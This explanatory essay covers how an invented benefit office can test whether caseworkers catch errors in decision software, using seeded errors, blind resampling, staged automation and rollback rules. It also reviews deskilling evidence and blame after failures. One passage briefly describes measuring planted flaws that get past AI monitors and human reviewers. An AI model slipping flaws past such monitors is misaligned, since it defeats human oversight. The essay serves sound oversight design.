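An official who spends three minutes on an account change may or may not notice the sister's name on the bank statement. The office can learn how often officials notice such things only by testing them. The share of the software's outputs that officials override is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor substitute for testing.

### Why an override rate proves little

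In the invented benefit office, the software is wrong in 5 percent of its recommended refusals, and caseworkers override 4.85 percent of them, or about 146 a month. By the earlier calculation, about 86 of those overrides, or 59 percent, are themselves mistakes, so the close match between the two rates doesn't show that caseworkers are finding the software's mistakes.

Much better or much worse caseworkers could produce the same override rate:

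| Caseworkers | Wrongful refusals reversed, out of 150 | Correct refusals overturned, out of 2,850 | Overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 135 | 11 | 146 | 26 |
| As in the invented office | 60 | 86 | 146 | 176 |
| Picking files at random | 7 | 139 | 146 | 282 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI that writes, protects and tests software, lists comparing the override rate with the machine's error rate among its signs of effective review. If people never override fallible software, they aren't correcting its errors, but an override rate above zero that matches the error rate doesn't prove that they overrode the right decisions. The EDPS checklist also suggests override frequency as a performance indicator, alongside the error detection rate. A manager with a target for overrides could meet it by having staff overturn more refusals,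 whether or not those refusals were correct.

A useful test has to measure both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists formulas for this. Over-reliance, for example, is the number of correct first answers that people change to wrong ones on the AI's advice, divided by the number of cases where they and the AI initially disagreed. The benefit office can't calculate over-reliance from its ordinary records, because caseworkers see the word "refuse" before they form their own opinion.

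### Planting errors

The office can measure what share of the software's mistakes caseworkers catch by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real or simulated cases. Suppose it plants 100 and caseworkers catch 60. Because chance has a large effect in a sample this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 50 to 69 percent. If caseworkers caught 60 percent of 400 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to about 55 to 65 percent.

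Even the bottom of the first range is above the 40 percent in the earlier calculations. The caseworkers may be better than the office assumed, or the planted errors may be easier to spot than the software's own. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (2026) describes the problem of planted errors being too easy to spot in a test with 100 errors planted in research papers. The first errors were so basic that AI models found them immediately, and making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The benefit office could easily plant a wrong total, but a more realistic test would remove the sister's letter from the file, so that a caseworker could discover the loan only by phoning the claimant, played by a colleague.

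A test with planted errors doesn't measure how often caseworkers overturn correct refusals. The office could add correct files to the test, but it would need a great many. If caseworkers overturned 3 out of 100, the true rate could be from about 1 to 8.5 percent. That range is too wide to tell whether review helps, because when caseworkers catch 40 percent of errors, review reduces the number of errors only if they overturn fewer than about 2.1 percent of correct refusals. Rechecking real overrides would be less work. At 12 minutes each, all 146 in a month would take about 29 hours.

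Adding test files to the queue must not put anyone's rent at risk. The safest are copies of closed claims with the names and account numbers changed, kept where the system cannot pay or refuse them. The office should count the 20 hours that 100 test files take as part of the workload, or real claimants will wait longer. Caseworkers should know that the queue contains test files, but not which ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test cases confidential and replacing them regularly, because someone who knows them can do well on the test and badly on everything else.

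Planting errors on a caseworker's screen tests only the caseworker. For companies that use AI agents in their own research, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a broader measure, the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The benefit office could do something similar by sending applications from invented claimants through the whole process.

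The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tested the federal health insurance marketplace with fictitious applicants. According to GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), the marketplace approved all four applicants in October 2024, although GAO never sent the documents it had requested for some of them. Of 20 fictitious applicants for 2025, 18 still had subsidised cover that September. Their subsidies came to more than $10,000 a month, so realistic tests can be expensive. GAO warns that the results can't be generalised to all enrollees.

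GAO was looking for people who get money they shouldn't. To find wrongful refusals, the benefit office would have to invent claimants who are entitled to help, such as a woman whose sister lent her a deposit. These invented claims could reveal that the form has no space for loans, a problem that no test of caseworkers would find.

### Deciding a random sample again

Planted errors cover only mistakes somebody thought of. To find others, the office can draw a random sample of real claims and have someone decide them again without seeing the software's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision.

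The US food-benefit programme, SNAP, rechecks many cases, though not necessarily blind. State administrators draw a random sample of households every month, according to Chohlas-Wood's *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026). State auditors then re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. The interviews matter because the file may not show a job that the claimant never mentioned. States check about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then reviews about half of those again, according to FOX 5 New York's *USDA*.

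USDA (2026) put the combined rate of overpayments and underpayments at 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6 percent or more may have to pay part of the cost of benefits. This gives states a reason to find few errors, so the federal recheck is important. People who redecide claims in the benefit office shouldn't report to the manager whose results they are measuring.

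The payment error rate covers only households that received benefits, so it misses people whom a state wrongly turned away. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports a separate measure that includes them. In fiscal 2023, 17 percent of decisions to deny, stop or suspend benefits were wrong. The published headline rate was 44.5 percent because it also counts late or unclear letters and procedural mistakes. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* lists combined rates for fiscal 2024 of 82 percent for Georgia and 18 percent for Idaho, but these totals don't show how much of the gap comes from wrong decisions. An office should report wrong decisions separately, because otherwise it could improve its figures just by fixing its letters.

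The EDPS gives 10 percent as an example of a sampling rate and wants samples to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. For refusals, the benefit office would sample 300 a month from all the cases the software recommended refusing, including those that caseworkers overrode. About 15 of those recommendations would be wrong, and caseworkers would have caught about six. After six months, the sample would contain about 90 real errors, 36 of them caught, and the office could estimate that caseworkers catch roughly 30 to 50 percent of errors. Sampling is slower than seeding, but it tests caseworkers on errors the software really makes.

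The office can use the same sample to compare its decisions with those the software would have made alone. It should split the results by whether the software was right, because a single average would hide any difference between the two cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports an experiment in which showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

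If each new decision takes half an hour, including a call to the claimant (an invented figure), 300 decisions a month would take 150 hours, more than one full-time caseworker has available. The office could save time by checking only suspicious claims. Chohlas-Wood's simulations suggest this can work well for correcting errors before payment. Combining risk scores with AI that flags specific discrepancies cost about a seventh as much as using risk scores alone, though that result depends on assumptions, such as the AI flagging 80 percent of the errors visible in a file. For measuring the error rate, a smaller random sample is better, because suspicious claims contain more errors than others and would exaggerate the rate.

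### What appeals and review times can add

Appeals undercount mistakes because many people with good cases never appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that they may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them. Suppose that of the 90 households the office still wrongly refuses each month, 18 appeal and 15 win (invented figures). A manager who counted only successful appeals would put the error rate at 0.5 percent of the 3,000 cases, when wrongful refusals alone make up 3 percent. The manager would also miss wrongful grants, because people don't appeal when they get too much money.

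A sudden rise in successful appeals is still a useful warning, but a fall may only mean that the appeal form has become harder to find. The office can also copy the real mistake behind each successful appeal into its seeded tests.

Review times show little more than which reviews were rushed, so they are most useful alongside tests with planted errors. If caseworkers catch most planted errors in the morning but few after their twentieth file, the office has found a workload problem that an average catch rate would not show.

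### Giving a decision to the software

The earlier analysis left one kind of refusal that software might decide alone, where the claimant has confirmed the income figures and declined a hearing. Suppose these make up 1,000 (an invented figure) of the 3,000 cases each month. Automating them would save 200 hours of review. Cutting every review from 12 minutes to eight would save as much, but it would leave caseworkers less time for disputed claims. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes a similar argument for widening what the machine may do within set limits instead of giving each approval less attention. It also predicts that sampled audits will catch more than individual approvals when volumes are high, but this is still a hypothesis.

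The office should decide what evidence it needs before it sees any results. It might require strong evidence that the software wrongly refuses fewer than 1 percent of these claimants, with separate figures for groups such as the self-employed. The handover could then go in stages:

1. Caseworkers keep deciding, while the office records what the software would have done.
2. The software decides 100 randomly chosen claims a month. A caseworker checks each one within two days, in time to correct a mistake before the rent is due.
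3. The software decides half of these claims, and the office checks a random sample.
4. The software decides all but 100 a month, which caseworkers continue to decide for comparison.

Each stage should end when the office has checked enough cases, not on a fixed date. To rule out an error rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, the second stage needs about 300 cases without a wrongful refusal, or three months of cases. If the checks find one wrongful refusal, the stage needs about 470 cases in total. A named official should approve each move and record the evidence for it, so that there is someone to ask later why the office relaxed its checks.

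### When nothing has gone wrong yet

When a year passes with few problems, the software and the caseworkers have produced that record together. Managers may then feel that the checks are no longer worth their cost, but if caseworkers have been catching errors that would have harmed 60 households a month, removing the caseworkers would let such errors through.

A check that finds no mistakes can also be too small to prove much. If 3 percent of automated refusals were wrong, a check of 100 would still find no mistakes about one time in 20. With that error rate and 1,000 refusals a month, the office would wrongly refuse 30 households a month. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence, because nobody has checked those cases.

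An office should set dates for repeating its tests, because conditions change even when nobody has reported a problem. GAO found, for example, that the agency running the US insurance marketplace had not updated its fraud risk assessment since 2018, although the programme and its controls had changed. The office should also record near misses, such as a wrong refusal that a caseworker caught before the letter went out.

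### Taking a decision back

The office should need less evidence to pause automation than to extend it, because waiting for certainty means letting more households receive wrong decisions. A bad month in a small sample may still be bad luck, so a pause shouldn't automatically become permanent. The office could agree on rules like these in advance:

| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
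| The software's error rate in the random sample exceeds the agreed limit | Caseworkers take back that type of claim while staff check a larger sample |
| The same fault appears in several claims | An operator stops the affected refusals at once, and staff reopen earlier ones |
| Caseworkers catch too few seeded errors | Managers reduce workloads, improve the screen or add a second check, then test again |
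| The supplier changes the model | The new version runs on recent claims and seeded errors without deciding anything, then starts again at the second stage |
| The law or the mix of claims changes | Caseworkers decide the affected claims until a new sample shows how the software handles them |

A reversal can be partial. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital restricts a diagnostic AI to certain groups of patients and suspends it for the conditions where it has failed. If a large employer starts paying its workers daily and the software misreads their wages, the benefit office could return only those workers' claims to human decision-makers.

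An office can take a decision back from an automated system only if enough of its staff can still make it. It should keep a list of trained staff who could return to the work, and it should rehearse the switch.

### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible growths. From then on, the centres did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

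Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, less than before it arrived. Lost skill could explain that, but so could different patients or a heavier workload, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination lasted. Venet Osmani,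 a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also saw several reasons not to conclude that AI alone was responsible.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent before AI to 39.5 percent while using it, then to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age, their rate after AI was no better than their rate before it.

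The Norwegian trial is reassuring, though it can't rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Together, these results suggest that a few months with AI may do little harm to experienced people's skills, but they don't show what happens after years of use, or to people who never learned to work without it.

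The usual remedy is regular practice without AI, which both the EDPS and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommend in some form. Neither colonoscopy study tested it. Doctors in the Polish centres still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI after the centres adopted it. If AI caused the decline, that unaided work was not enough to prevent it, and practice probably needs feedback as well.

In the benefit office, each of the five caseworkers could decide ten closed claims a month from the original documents and then see the correct answers. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take about 17 hours a month in total. Some should be ordinary claims that the software would have paid, since caseworkers no longer see these in their daily work. The office could also use the results to tell whether its staff were losing the ability to take decisions back from the software.

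### Who answers for a failure

When a system fails, investigators often start with the last person who touched it, who may then become the "moral crumple zone" mentioned earlier. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash. In the moral version, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level, a valve had stuck open, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

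In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

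The idea can excuse too much if people apply it to every operator. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish still accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, although their training and the cockpit's design made it harder. Several people can share responsibility, and an operator can make a real mistake that isn't the main cause.

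A fair review therefore asks what each person knew, what they could have done and how long they had. If the sister's loan led to a wrongful refusal and then an eviction, the benefit office would need these records:

| Who might have prevented it | What the review needs to know | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker | Could they see the deposits and change the classification? | The screen as it appeared that day, the documents opened, the review time and the number of files waiting |
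| The manager | Did the caseworker have enough time and support? | Staffing, targets and earlier complaints about workload |
| The team responsible for the classifier | Had anyone already reported misread loans? | Fault reports, with dates and replies |
| The supplier | Did it know about the fault and tell the office? | Test results, model versions and notices to customers |
| The senior official | What evidence supported using the system, and who could have stopped it? | Signed approvals, results of seeded tests and shutdown drills |

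The software may change after a decision, so the office has to save the version it used and what the caseworker saw. If the log recorded only "caseworker approved refusal", the caseworker would be the easiest person to blame, despite having the least control.

After a failure, staff should first help the claimant and stop the fault from harming others. They can then secure the records, look for similar claims and work out the causes. The EDPS recommends reviews that find root causes and feed the lessons into design and training, "not scapegoating". Discipline should wait for the results, because early accounts tend to focus on the operator. Elish contrasts Three Mile Island and Flight 447 with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. The press blamed the computer, but by the time the story became public, investigators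 had already spent months on it and found the manufacturer at fault.

Hindsight also makes a mistake look more obvious than it was. Someone who knows about the loan will see it immediately in the three deposits. The office can test whether other caseworkers would have noticed it by putting a disguised copy of the file into the ordinary queues of the other four. If three of them also refuse the claim, punishing the caseworker who signed the original refusal won't protect the next claimant.
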